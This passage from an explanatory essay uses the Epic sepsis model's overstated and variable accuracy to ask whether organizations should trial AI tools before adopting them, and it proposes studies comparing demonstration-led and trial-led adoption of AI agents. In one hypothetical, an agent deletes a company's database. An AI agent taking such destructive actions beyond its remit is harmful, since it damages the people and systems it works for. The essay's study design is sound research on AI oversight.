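Medicine offers better evidence about what happens when organizations adopt a prediction tool without testing it themselves. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the electronic health records company Epic Systems released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from their records and alerts staff. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News'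 *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Researchers usually score sepsis prediction models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold tested, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and flagged 18% of all hospitalizations.

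Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better by producing fewer false alarms. Raising the threshold would not have improved the AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. One of the study's own researchers offered a better defense, saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic used billing codes to define sepsis, while the researchers used a definition they considered more meaningful for patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor had already begun to suspect an infection.

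Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that later studies of the original model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Epic's figures could therefore have been accurate for the hospitals it studied but badly wrong for another hospital that bought the model.

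Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. More than 100 organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

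The new version still raises many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and nobody could have learned this from Epic's average results. The AUC also fell to between 0.72 and 0.83 when the researchers evaluated each score from a patient's stay separately.

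This history strongly supports local trials, which Wong and colleagues say hospitals commonly skip. But it doesn't show that demonstrations mislead people. Epic had measured results from many patients, far more evidence than a demonstration provides, and the published studies don't record what persuaded each hospital. Many hospitals may have used the model because it came with records software they already owned. The model only alerted staff, who still decided on treatment, so hospitals were not giving it autonomy.

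The improvement does not show how much local tuning helped, either. All four health systems tuned the second version before using it, so Wong and colleagues could not tell how it would have performed without tuning. Epic had also changed the type of model and corrected some earlier flaws.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

No published study appears to compare companies that chose an agent after a demonstration with companies that chose one after a trial. In the closest comparison, by Challapally and colleagues, about 67% of the AI tools that companies bought or developed with an outside partner reached deployment, compared with about 33% of the tools that companies built themselves.

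Even these numbers are hard to interpret. The researchers call them success rates in one passage, but in a table they label almost the same figures as shares of all deployments. If they are shares, they have the same flaw as a list of failures, because they depend on how many projects of each kind companies started, and the researchers had no precise count of those. The researchers also warn that companies that buy tools may differ in skill and appetite for risk from companies that build them. Knowing whether a company bought or built a tool also doesn't tell us whether it relied on a demonstration, since a buyer can run a careful trial and an internal team can adopt its own tool after one good demonstration.

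### A study that could answer the question

A useful study would begin before anyone knows how the adoption turns out. When a company decides to use an agent, researchers would record who made the decision, what those people had seen the agent do, and how many of the company's own tasks it had attempted by then. They would also record the agent's job, model and access to each system, and the backups and other controls in place before the first demonstration. Asking afterward would be much less reliable, because managers whose agent has deleted a database may remember the demonstration as more important than it was.

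Researchers would then follow every company for a year, including those that abandon the project or stop responding. They would count abandonment and harm separately, and record how many agents and tasks each company ran. The people judging whether an incident was serious should not know how the company chose its agent. All the companies would need the same logging, or those that track incidents more closely would again look worse.

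The study would need about 430 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, if 5% of trial-led adopters and 10% of demonstration-led ones had a serious failure within a year. If the rates were 1% and 2%, it would need about 2,300 in each. An insurer could collect much of the data from application forms and claims, but it would miss companies that never apply.

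Random assignment would handle confounding better. A large company that receives hundreds of proposals for agents could let managers decide on a random half after the usual demonstration, and require a trial on the company's own tasks before they decide on the rest. Separate backups and spending limits for every agent would keep the experiment from causing a disaster. Within those limits, managers would have to be free to choose how much access to grant, because that choice is part of what the experiment measures.

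This experiment could produce a first result long before any agent failed. If managers who had seen only a demonstration gave their agents more autonomy than managers who had seen trial results, that would be direct evidence that demonstrations lead to earlier autonomy. If both groups gave their agents the same autonomy, any later difference in harm would need another explanation, such as trials having weeded out the worse agents.
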